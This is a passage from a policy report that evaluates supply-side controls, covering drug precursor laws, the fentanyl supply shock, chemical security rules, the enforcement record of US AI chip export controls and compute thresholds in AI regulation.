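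A 2023 study by Freylejer and Orr, which Giommoni and colleagues summarise, measured this displacement more directly. It estimated that the controls raised domestic production costs by 114 to 190 per cent. The imported share of methamphetamine rose from about 60 per cent to between 75 and 85 per cent near the Mexican border, and from 40 per cent to between 60 and 75 per cent in the areas farthest from it. The extra imports cancelled 62 to 83 per cent of the price increase that the controls would otherwise have caused.

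Mississippi went further in 2010 and required a doctor's prescription. *Are Prescription-only Precursor Control Laws a Prescription to Lower the Social Costs* (Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, 2014) compared the state with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other places that resembled Mississippi before the law. The mixture consisted almost entirely of Kentucky, Tennessee and the District of Columbia. Over the next two years, police seized 1,209 small laboratories in Mississippi, 65 per cent fewer than the 3,500 in the synthetic control. When the economists applied the same method to 49 places without such a law, none had as large a fall. The Mississippi police may have searched less once the law had passed, but that would be a surprisingly large change in effort.

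The law had no detectable effect on the price of methamphetamine. The laboratories in the study could make at most about 200 doses per batch, and roughly 80 per cent of the methamphetamine that Americans used came from Mexico. Restrictions in Mexico could also displace production to the United States. Cunningham and colleagues note that small laboratories there became more active again when Mexico restricted imports of the main ingredient in 2008 and 2009.

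The main benefit of the prescription law was therefore fewer dangerous home laboratories. In 2005, cleaning them up cost the country about $29 million, and the burns, other injuries and deaths they caused cost about $32 million. The total social cost of methamphetamine was about $23 billion. Even a national law that eliminated every small laboratory would have saved only about $61 million a year. If each prescription cost a patient $61 in fees and lost time, a million extra prescriptions would cancel the saving. Far more than a million Americans catch a cold each year, though many would choose a different medicine.

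### Why most drug precursor controls failed

Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions, most of them American, and judged 14 interventions effective and 23 ineffective. Five of the ten controls on wholesale trade worked, compared with seven of the 25 controls on retail sales. The other two interventions closed companies that had diverted chemicals, one in the United States and one in Mexico, and both worked. The numbers are small, but controls seem to work better where a few large sellers handle the ingredient.

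The review's standard for success is fairly generous. Four of the 14 effective interventions were American state laws, and they qualified because police found fewer laboratories. If success means less drug use or less harm to users, no more than ten of the 37 interventions succeeded.

The failures had three main causes. One was that some regulators restricted chemicals that producers were not using. In 2005, for example, the United States regulated mixtures containing a heroin ingredient, but producers normally bought the ingredient in pure form, and the market did not change. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that the rule may have kept producers from switching to mixtures later. This is plausible but hard to test, because researchers cannot observe a switch that never happened.

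Other controls affected only small producers. Retail limits in North America closed laboratories without making the drug scarcer, because large producers do not buy their ingredients at pharmacies. The remaining controls failed through displacement, which can shift an activity to more capable groups. After Canada introduced controls in 2003, the purity of methamphetamine in the United States rose by about 14 to 16 percentage points in each of the first two phases, apparently because Mexican producers replaced the lost supply. In the Czech Republic, the trade moved to more organised criminal groups, which bought ingredients in neighbouring countries with weaker rules.

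| Control | Main measured change | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| US law of 1989, effect on heroin | Price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2 to 5 years |
| US law of 1989, effect on cocaine | Price up 36%, purity down 4% | 1 to 2 years |
| US company closure, 1995 | Methamphetamine price tripled, hospital admissions down 50% | 4 months for price, up to 18 months for admissions |
| US state limits on cold medicines, 2004 to 2006 | Laboratories down 36%, no detected change in price or use | No market shortage detected |
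| US rule on a cocaine-processing chemical, 2006 | Price up 100%, past-year use down 32% | At least 7 years |
| Mexican company closure, 2007 | Past-year methamphetamine use in the United States down 35% | Partial recovery by 2013 |

Methamphetamine producers usually recovered fastest from controls. They can change ingredients and move their laboratories, while cocaine and heroin depend on crops that grow in particular regions and on processing chemicals with fewer alternatives. How long a control works therefore seems to depend more on the producers' options than on how strict the rule is. But none of the 26 studies examined enforcement in depth, so strictness could matter more than the results suggest.

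The most surprising result is the seven-year effect of the 2006 cocaine rule. Giommoni and colleagues suggest a good test, checking whether cocaine also became scarcer in other countries. It should have if the American rule disrupted production in South America, because every country's cocaine comes from there. Until somebody checks, it would be unwise to treat such a long effect as typical.

Seven of the 26 studies had a high risk that unrelated events influenced their results. The review includes no studies of fentanyl, the synthetic opioid that has caused most American overdose deaths in recent years. The long-term record for methamphetamine is poor. Midgette and Reuter report in *The Dynamics of US Drug Markets* (2024) that the drug is now cheaper and more potent than in the early 1990s. They think precursor controls may have encouraged producers to innovate.

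### The fentanyl supply shock

American overdose deaths fell from 105,007 in 2023 to 79,384 in 2024, and the provisional count for 2025 is 68,632 (Liu, 2026, *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*). Deaths involving fentanyl and similar opioids fell by about a third in 2024. Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) argue in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* that a major disruption of the fentanyl trade explains much of this fall, and that Chinese controls on precursors may have caused the disruption.

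Several kinds of evidence suggest a fentanyl shortage. Fentanyl powder was about half as pure at the end of 2024 as in May 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*. Police seized less fentanyl, and Reddit users began writing about a fentanyl "drought" in mid-2023. Deaths also fell in Canada around the same time. Canada has quite different drug policies, including centres where people can use drugs under supervision, but its illegal producers also buy ingredients from China.

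China's part in the shortage is much less certain. In 2019, China placed all fentanyl-related substances under control. Direct exports of the finished drug became less important, and Mexican groups made fentanyl from Chinese ingredients instead, another case of displacement. After a summit with the United States in November 2023, Chinese authorities arrested about 300 people and moved to restrict about 55 more substances. But deaths had started falling months earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026). Keith Humphreys, who co-wrote the study, suggests that China may have begun its crackdown before announcing it. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution doubts this, because relations between the two countries were tense and China would have wanted to publicise its efforts.

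The timing also counts against the shortage as a full explanation for the decline in deaths. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) reports that overdose death rates peaked in eight states in 2020, in 17 in 2021 and in 20 more before mid-2023. A shock in mid-2023 cannot have started the decline in those states, but it could have accelerated it, since every region had its sharpest slowdown in deaths in 2024.

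When fentanyl purity and overdose deaths are both falling, the correlation between them is easy to misread. Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, therefore repeated a published analysis with regional data and negative controls, which are indicators that purity should not affect. If purity appears to predict those indicators too, its correlation with deaths is more likely to reflect a shared trend than cause and effect. Dasgupta considers the regional evidence a reason for caution about attributing the fall in deaths to any single outside cause.

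In a commentary that the Cato Institute summarises, Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal argue instead that overdose deaths were unusually high during the pandemic and have returned to their long-term trend. They do not rule out a supply shock as well. Friedman, Palamar and colleagues (2026), in *US overdose mortality saw first drop below the Jalal-Burke exponential growth curve*, found that deaths fell well below the trend in 2024, so a return to trend can explain only part of the decline.

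Users may also have become more careful. Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, describe how a veterinary tranquilliser spread through the opioid supply from east to west. The fall in deaths later followed roughly the same path. In one set of interviews, 46 of 52 people said they had responded to the tranquilliser by using less, changing how they took the drug, or stopping. This is believable because the tranquilliser causes severe skin wounds, but the evidence comes mostly from interviews. Midgette and Reuter think that wider access to naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, cannot explain such a large fall. They still call the decline largely a puzzle, even though Reuter also co-wrote the supply shock study.

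Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* points out that purity and quantity are different. Dealers could sell as many pills as before with less fentanyl in each. But we would expect weaker pills if fentanyl became scarce, and they could save lives even if sales did not fall. A supply shock therefore seems likely to have contributed to the decline in deaths. Liu calls it plausible but not settled, and the same can fairly be said of China's role in it.

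Better market data might have resolved more of this dispute. In 2017, the DEA stopped giving outside researchers the detailed price and purity records that had helped economists measure the effects of the earlier methamphetamine laws.

The fentanyl disruption has already lasted longer than the methamphetamine shortage of 1995. Purity in seized fentanyl powder fell from 19.5 per cent in 2023 to 10.3 per cent in 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *What If We Paid Suppliers to Keep Precursor Chemicals Out of the Illicit Market?* (2026). But the disruption may not last much longer. Fortune (2026) reports that Reuter and colleagues think deaths have recently been falling more slowly because producers in Canada and Mexico may have found other sources.

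### Chemicals for weapons and explosives

Precursor rules for weapons are much harder to evaluate because attacks are rare. Congress created an accidental experiment on 28 July 2023 when it let the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) expire. The programme began in 2007 and covered more than 300 chemicals that terrorists might steal or release. About 3,200 high-risk sites had to assess their weaknesses, carry out a security plan and have staff checked against a terrorist watchlist. When it lapsed, the government lost the power to inspect these sites or require the watchlist checks.

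A few years without an attack would reveal very little about the effect of the lapse. If the programme had reduced serious attacks from one every ten years to one every twenty, the chance of three years without an attack would be about 86 per cent with the programme and 74 per cent without it. Those chances are close, and telling the two rates apart reliably would take centuries. The lapse is also an imperfect test because companies could keep the fences and cameras they had already installed.

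Officials have had to rely on intermediate measures instead. The agency that ran CFATS reported that more than a third of its inspections found at least one security gap. This is decent evidence that sites neglect some precautions when nobody checks, but not that the gaps would have led to attacks. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that officials were not measuring how much sites reduced their vulnerability by carrying out their security plans. The effect on security was therefore unclear, even though it is easier to observe than the effect on attacks.

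The European Commission had similar difficulty evaluating the rules that preceded Regulation 2019/1148. It could count licences and reports of suspicious transactions, but not the attacks that the rules had prevented. It proposed stricter rules partly because attackers were still obtaining ingredients for home-made explosives, and partly because licensing differed so much between countries. These are sensible reasons for a change, but neither measures what the old rules achieved.

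The burden on lawful users is more certain. CFATS sites had to pay for security equipment, training and paperwork. In the EU, hobbyists and other private buyers may have to get a licence or buy a weaker product, while shops have to train staff and keep records for eighteen months. Small shops probably find this hardest, because they spread the cost over fewer sales.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a clearer record against states. In July 2023, the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared, and international inspectors verified the destruction. But international investigators have concluded that Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention in 2013. The treaty's verification system is much less reliable for what a government hides than for what it declares.

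### From drug producers to attackers

Drug markets have steady demand from repeat buyers, so a producer who loses a supplier loses income every week and has money to spend on finding a replacement. Someone planning a single attack usually has no such income and fewer criminal contacts, so a supplier's refusal may stop them for longer. But they may need to place only one order, which gives suppliers fewer chances to notice them than a drug producer, whose repeated orders may form a suspicious pattern.

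Controls that failed as drug policy might therefore work better against attacks. Limits on cold medicines did little to reduce drug use because small laboratories supplied only a small part of the market. With chemical weapons, a single small laboratory could cause a disaster, so removing 36 or 65 per cent of such laboratories would be a major achievement. But some people who stopped making methamphetamine could buy it from a dealer, while an attacker who cannot buy a finished weapon has more reason to keep trying to make one.

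Temporary shortages are also less useful against an attacker who can wait. During the 1995 shortage, each month of lower drug use prevented some harm, even though use later recovered. If an attacker waits eighteen months and then succeeds, the control has only postponed the harm. The delay helps mainly if police find the attacker, defences improve or the attacker gives up.

Precursor chemicals are used up in production, whereas a computer chip lasts for years and model weights never run out. A producer has to buy more chemicals for each batch, so suppliers get repeated chances to refuse. Closing a chemical supplier can therefore cause a shortage almost at once, but closing a website that distributes weights does not remove the copies people already have.

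The drug evidence is most useful for judging controls that depend on lists. Listing chemicals, dangerous DNA sequences or types of chip gives people a reason to look for alternatives just outside the list. Some drug producers already use chemicals designed to avoid controls. Finding such alternatives takes expertise that a capable AI model might provide, so controls on materials could weaken if controls on outputs fail. The existing studies cannot measure this effect, because the most recent intervention in Giommoni and colleagues' review dates from 2010.

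## Enforcement records of AI chip export controls

Chip export controls also restrict an ingredient, but they target a government and some of the world's largest companies. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to stop China from obtaining the most powerful AI chips. The court cases and congressional hearings that followed are the fullest record so far of how a control on compute works in practice.

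### Which chips need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes the export control rules, issues licences and inspects buyers. The Justice Department prosecutes violations. BIS wants to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips because of their military value, so the rules cover chipmaking machines as well as chips.

Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI. Its H100, released in 2022, does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800.

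A seller needs a licence to send these chips to China, or to a company headquartered there, even if that company takes delivery in another country. Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, so a sale between two Asian companies can need a US licence.

### Four years of revisions

The first rule applied only to chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia then made versions for China that exchanged data more slowly, including the H800, which did AI calculations as fast as the H100. BIS removed the data exchange criterion after a year. The rule had encouraged a substitute just outside its limits, as lists of drug precursors have, though Nvidia sold its substitute openly and legally.

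The October 2023 revision also extended the licence requirement to more countries because of the risk of diversion, according to Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities*. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and to more types of chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A month later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip factories and packaging companies new procedures for checking their customers.

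| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China |
| October 2023 | More chips, more countries, and Chinese companies' purchases abroad |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | Customer checks by chip factories and packagers |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China |
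| December 2025 | Permission to sell China the H200, a stronger chip |
| November 2026 | Licences for five more countries and limits on remote rental |

Some of the changes loosened the rules. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The Wire China reports that prosecutors announced a smuggling case the same day, and that many of the chips involved were H200s. Approving sales of a chip makes it harder for the US government to persuade juries and foreign governments that the chip is dangerous, though a government can have good reasons to punish unlicensed sales of a product it is willing to license.

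### The rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that cannot buy chips can rent them in another country's data centre and use them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) limits this practice. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November, before the public could comment.

Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or risk losing access to future exports. BIS will decide each application on its merits. The rule exempts systems that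 recommend products or posts on online shops and social media.

The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100 chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, its leading model of late 2024, so 760 such chips could do the same work in about five months. A training run of 10^26 operations would take them about ten years at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. The rule therefore mainly affects very large projects. To keep the same effect, BIS will have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

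The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller files reports. A Malaysian cloud company may have to wait for a licence that an American competitor in Malaysia does not need. BIS considers the five countries especially likely to be used for diversion, but Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence.

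The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now has to enforce, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said they had never seen this happen before. This may not affect the quality of the rule, but it is strange that the agency with the most enforcement experience did not write it.

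### Prosecutions

The largest American case concerns a server maker widely believed to be Super Micro Computer. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder, a manager and a contractor with diverting its servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of them allegedly went to China in about three weeks in the spring of 2025. The contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The charges against the other two are unproven, and Super Micro says it is not a defendant.

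The manufacturer audited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025, and a Commerce Department officer later inspected the servers. Prosecutors allege that the group prepared non-working replicas for both visits, after the real servers had gone to China. An insider who knows what auditors will look for can make an audit much less useful.

Other cases are smaller but still involve a lot of money:

- In October 2025, a Houston businessman and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The authorities seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.
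- A year later, prosecutors charged the owner of a California technology company with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers. An FBI official quoted in the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that the Chinese government was the buyer.
- In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers. They called a senior manager at Nvidia the central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). It was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee for illegal exports.

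In March 2026, American prosecutors also charged three people with trying to send chips worth millions of dollars to China through Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

The three largest American cases add up to about $3 billion, more than four-fifths of it from the Super Micro case. If the authorities missed just one other scheme of that size, the true total would be nearly twice as high. The cases show that large-scale smuggling occurs, but they can't be used to estimate how much of it the authorities miss. The true total would be about $6 billion if the authorities catch half of the smuggling by value, and about $30 billion if they catch a tenth.

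The cases are also slow. About ten months passed between the alleged shipments of spring 2025 and the charges. Chips last for years, so an arrest that late does little about the ones already in China.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they worked mainly from press reports and other public evidence, and had to judge how much those sources had missed.

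In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the previous three months. It based this on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who had direct knowledge of the trade. The figure is a minimum for a short period, so multiplying it by four would not give a reliable annual total.

Prosecutors usually give values in dollars, while Grunewald and Fist count chips. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, their median estimate is worth about $7 billion. The $510 million in servers that allegedly went to China in three weeks would contain about 10,000 chips, as many as their low estimate for all of 2024. If the allegation is true, the low estimate is probably much too low for 2025.

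These figures don't include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Those chips stay outside China, and until recently renting them was widely regarded as legal. However, they are nearly as useful for training a model as smuggled chips.

### Megaspeed

The most serious doubts about the controls now concern Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who favours tighter controls, recounts its history in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, drawing partly on The New York Times. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a new Singaporean company took ownership of it. Three weeks before the transfer, the United States had banned unlicensed chip sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centres,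 and it ended the year with $33 million in assets. It then won a large commitment from the Chinese technology company Alibaba and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. At the price assumed above, that would buy about 240,000 chips, more than the median estimate of all chips smuggled into China in 2024. Nobody outside the investigations knows how many of the chips from these deals, if any, went to China.

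Megaspeed faces two allegations. The first is that it sent chips to China. The second is that it was really a Chinese company, in which case the sales needed licences even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia. An inspector could test the first by counting chips in data centres, though the Super Micro case suggests that counting is not enough. Testing the second requires financial investigators, because it depends on who owned and controlled the company.

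McGuire adds that Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. One seller's refusal did not stop the supply, which is the reliability problem in Kraakman's theory of gatekeepers. The problem arose even though almost every chip originally came from Nvidia.

### Jensen Huang's testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said this happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers, and that the final users were hard to identify because they were not Nvidia's customers.

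Nvidia maintains that it has complied with the law. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the committee that, to the best of his belief, Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. He also denied having believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

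This defence concerns what Nvidia believed, but under American export law a seller can also "know" something if it is aware of a high probability of it or deliberately avoids the facts. Investigators therefore need to find out what warning signs Nvidia saw and whether it followed them up. Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom American officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence, makes this more urgent. Huang denies having shared confidential information.

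In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia put profits ahead of security. McGuire considers the most important question of the hearings to be how many chips were diverted, and Huang did not answer it.

### Enforceability

BIS has few resources for a job this large. In fiscal year 2025, it had about $191 million to enforce export controls on everything from aircraft parts to chemicals. The servers allegedly sent to China in three weeks of that year were worth more than two and a half times that budget. BIS also had only one export control officer stationed in Southeast Asia.

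More inspectors would probably help. If an inspector costs $500,000 a year, fifty more would cost $25 million a year, or 1 per cent of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. But they would have to do more than count boxes, and they would need the cooperation of the countries that host the data centres. The new rule adds to their work because it covers what customers do with chips over the internet as well as where the chips are.

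For now, the government relies heavily on sellers to check buyers. Nvidia sells to server makers, who sell to data centres, who rent to users. Each seller has a reason to check its own customer, but it also earns money from the sale and knows less about the customer's customers. McGuire sees the Megaspeed affair as a warning about leaving enforcement to private companies.

Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. It has also developed Fleet Intelligence, which helps verify the identity and location of chips. This could work considerably better than warehouse visits, because a replica cannot do a real chip's calculations. But Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept it. Those with something to hide have the most reason to refuse, so voluntary adoption would miss many of the chips that most need checking.

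Large data centres are detectable in principle, as Sastry and colleagues argue, but the record suggests that detecting them takes more inspectors, data and political will than the United States has provided.

### Costs to companies and their customers

Nvidia's accounts directly measure one cost of export controls. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, the company wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. It also lost $2.5 billion in sales in the same quarter and expected to lose another $8 billion in the next. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said later that year that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter of the write-off was still $44 billion, 69 per cent more than a year earlier. When demand exceeds supply, a company can sell many of the chips it would have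 sent to China to buyers elsewhere, but Nvidia could not easily do this with the H20, which it had designed for Chinese customers.

Smaller suppliers may have fewer alternatives. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls. These suppliers lost a combined $130 billion in stock market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. They also became more likely to stop selling to Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the study found no evidence that they replaced their lost Chinese customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries.

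The study covers many technologies, so the $130 billion is not the cost of the AI chip rules. It also reflects investors' expectations, which may have been wrong. The fall in sales to unrestricted customers is more informative here, because it is a side effect that does not appear in the text of a rule. A cautious company may refuse any buyer who looks slightly risky, so the new rule could lead sellers to turn away honest companies in Singapore or Brazil.

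Chinese chip makers have benefited. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, earned about 2.9 billion yuan ($400 million) in the first half of 2025, more than forty times as much as a year earlier, though from a very low base. *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival* (Frank, 2026) describes how Huawei has also become an important supplier of AI chips despite years of American restrictions. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because the Chinese government has long wanted its own chip industry, but the removal of the leading foreign competitor very likely contributed.

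### Effects on Chinese developers

Chinese developers say that the controls have hindered them. In 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said restrictions on advanced chips were a bigger problem than money. In December 2025, DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to its smaller amount of training compute. A month later, Justin Lin of Alibaba said that serving existing customers took up most of its Qwen model team's resources, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to research.

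These statements are not conclusive, because a shortage of chips is a convenient excuse for a weaker product. Buyers' behaviour is better evidence, since they would not pay smugglers or rent data centres abroad if they could easily get equally good chips at home. The prosecutions are therefore a sign that the controls leak, but also that they have some effect.

Estimates of computing power also suggest a large gap. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and found that the United States had about 75 per cent of their total performance and China about 15 per cent. The sample covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and Chinese companies may have become more secretive about their systems. American companies also had more money to spend, so the controls cannot account for the whole gap.

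DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The first version of the export controls allowed these sales even though the H800 was nearly as useful as the restricted chips. V3 is therefore better evidence that the first version was badly designed, though it is sometimes presented as proof that export controls do not work.

The controls seem to have made large-scale training in China slower and more expensive without preventing it. Nobody has produced a good estimate of the delay. The rules changed almost every year, and we can't observe how training in China would have progressed without them.

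### The dispute over tighter controls

Huang argues that the United States is safest when the world builds its AI on American technology. He would therefore let American companies sell older chips abroad, with the government's permission, while giving American customers the newest ones first. He thinks a ban gives up revenue that could pay for research and encourages Chinese developers to write software for Huawei's chips instead, after which they may not switch back.

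Defenders of the controls reply that China cannot make enough good chips to replace those it cannot buy. In June 2025, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei would produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If that was right, smuggling could have been almost as important a source of chips for China as Huawei, and stopping it would be well worth the effort.

Much of the disagreement depends on what limits Chinese chip production. If Chinese factories lack customers, a ban on Nvidia's chips helps them by providing some. If they lack machines, extra demand does little to raise their output for now, although higher profits still pay for research. A lack of machines seems the more convincing explanation for the most advanced chips, because China cannot buy the best machines for making them. Controls on chips therefore work better alongside strict controls on chipmaking equipment.

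Two export control bills were pending in Congress in early December 2026, and McGuire expected both to pass by the end of the year. According to McGuire, the AI Overwatch Act would prohibit sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, to China for at least 18 months, so a president could not simply change the policy. The MATCH Act would strengthen controls on chipmaking equipment, including by banning exports to China of all immersion lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. The lithography ban would be easier to enforce in one respect, because the machines are enormous, few in number and dependent on ASML for maintenance, but it would need the Dutch government's cooperation, or at least its tolerance.

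McGuire also points out that existing rules do not prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese companies inside the United States. One such company may have supplied Megaspeed. Congress or BIS could close this gap without a new theory of export control.

### States and small groups

These controls are meant to slow a rival state, so their enforcement record is weak evidence about whether they would stop terrorists or lone attackers. China has billions of dollars, its own chip industry and companies that can rent whole data centres. A control that China partly evades might still stop a small group completely, if the group had to train a leading model from scratch.

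A small group would rarely need to evade export controls. It could use a public chatbot, or download an open-weight model and run it on a few chips that it can legally buy or rent. American export rules do not restrict Americans who buy chips for use in the United States, and the new limit on rental starts at hundreds of chips. Even perfect enforcement against China would leave these options open.

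The evidence about checking buyers also applies beyond chips. Megaspeed qualified as a Singaporean customer on paper, and the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly gave auditors convincing documents and fake equipment. A DNA supplier that checks only whether a customer has a registered company and a plausible address could make similar mistakes, although it can also screen the order.

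## Measurements of training compute and capability

Export controls affect who can obtain chips. Compute thresholds leave developers free to train, but attach legal duties to any model trained with more than a set number of operations. Recent measurements have weakened the assumption behind these thresholds, that a model's training compute indicates how dangerous it could be.

### Thresholds in current law

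| Rule | Threshold in operations | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
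| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the federal government about training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |

The European threshold is a presumption, since a developer can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing one. California's threshold is firmer. It includes compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning (extra training for particular purposes) or reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers), according to the California Department of Technology.

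SB 53 places its heaviest requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must explain whether and how they manage risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the law sets no particular standard for doing so, according to a California Assembly analysis. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe. Bad publicity is probably a greater threat than the fine to a company of this size.

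### Counting the operations

During training, a language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every parameter (another name for a weight) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many operations as the prediction did. The total is therefore about six operations per parameter per token:

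Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones. DeepSeek's V3, one of the best open-weight models of 2024, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, well below all three current thresholds.

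An inspector can check such an estimate of training compute against the hardware used. DeepSeek's 2.8 million chip-hours, at 40 per cent of the chips' maximum speed, would allow about 4 × 10^24 operations. The two estimates differ by about a fifth, which hardly matters when the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of whom each threshold affects. If an H100 chip runs at 40 per cent of its maximum speed and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, 10^25 cost $14 million and 10^23 cost $140,000. These figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments. Even so, a university laboratory could afford $140,000, while $140 million is a budget for a very large company.

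### How quickly the requirement falls

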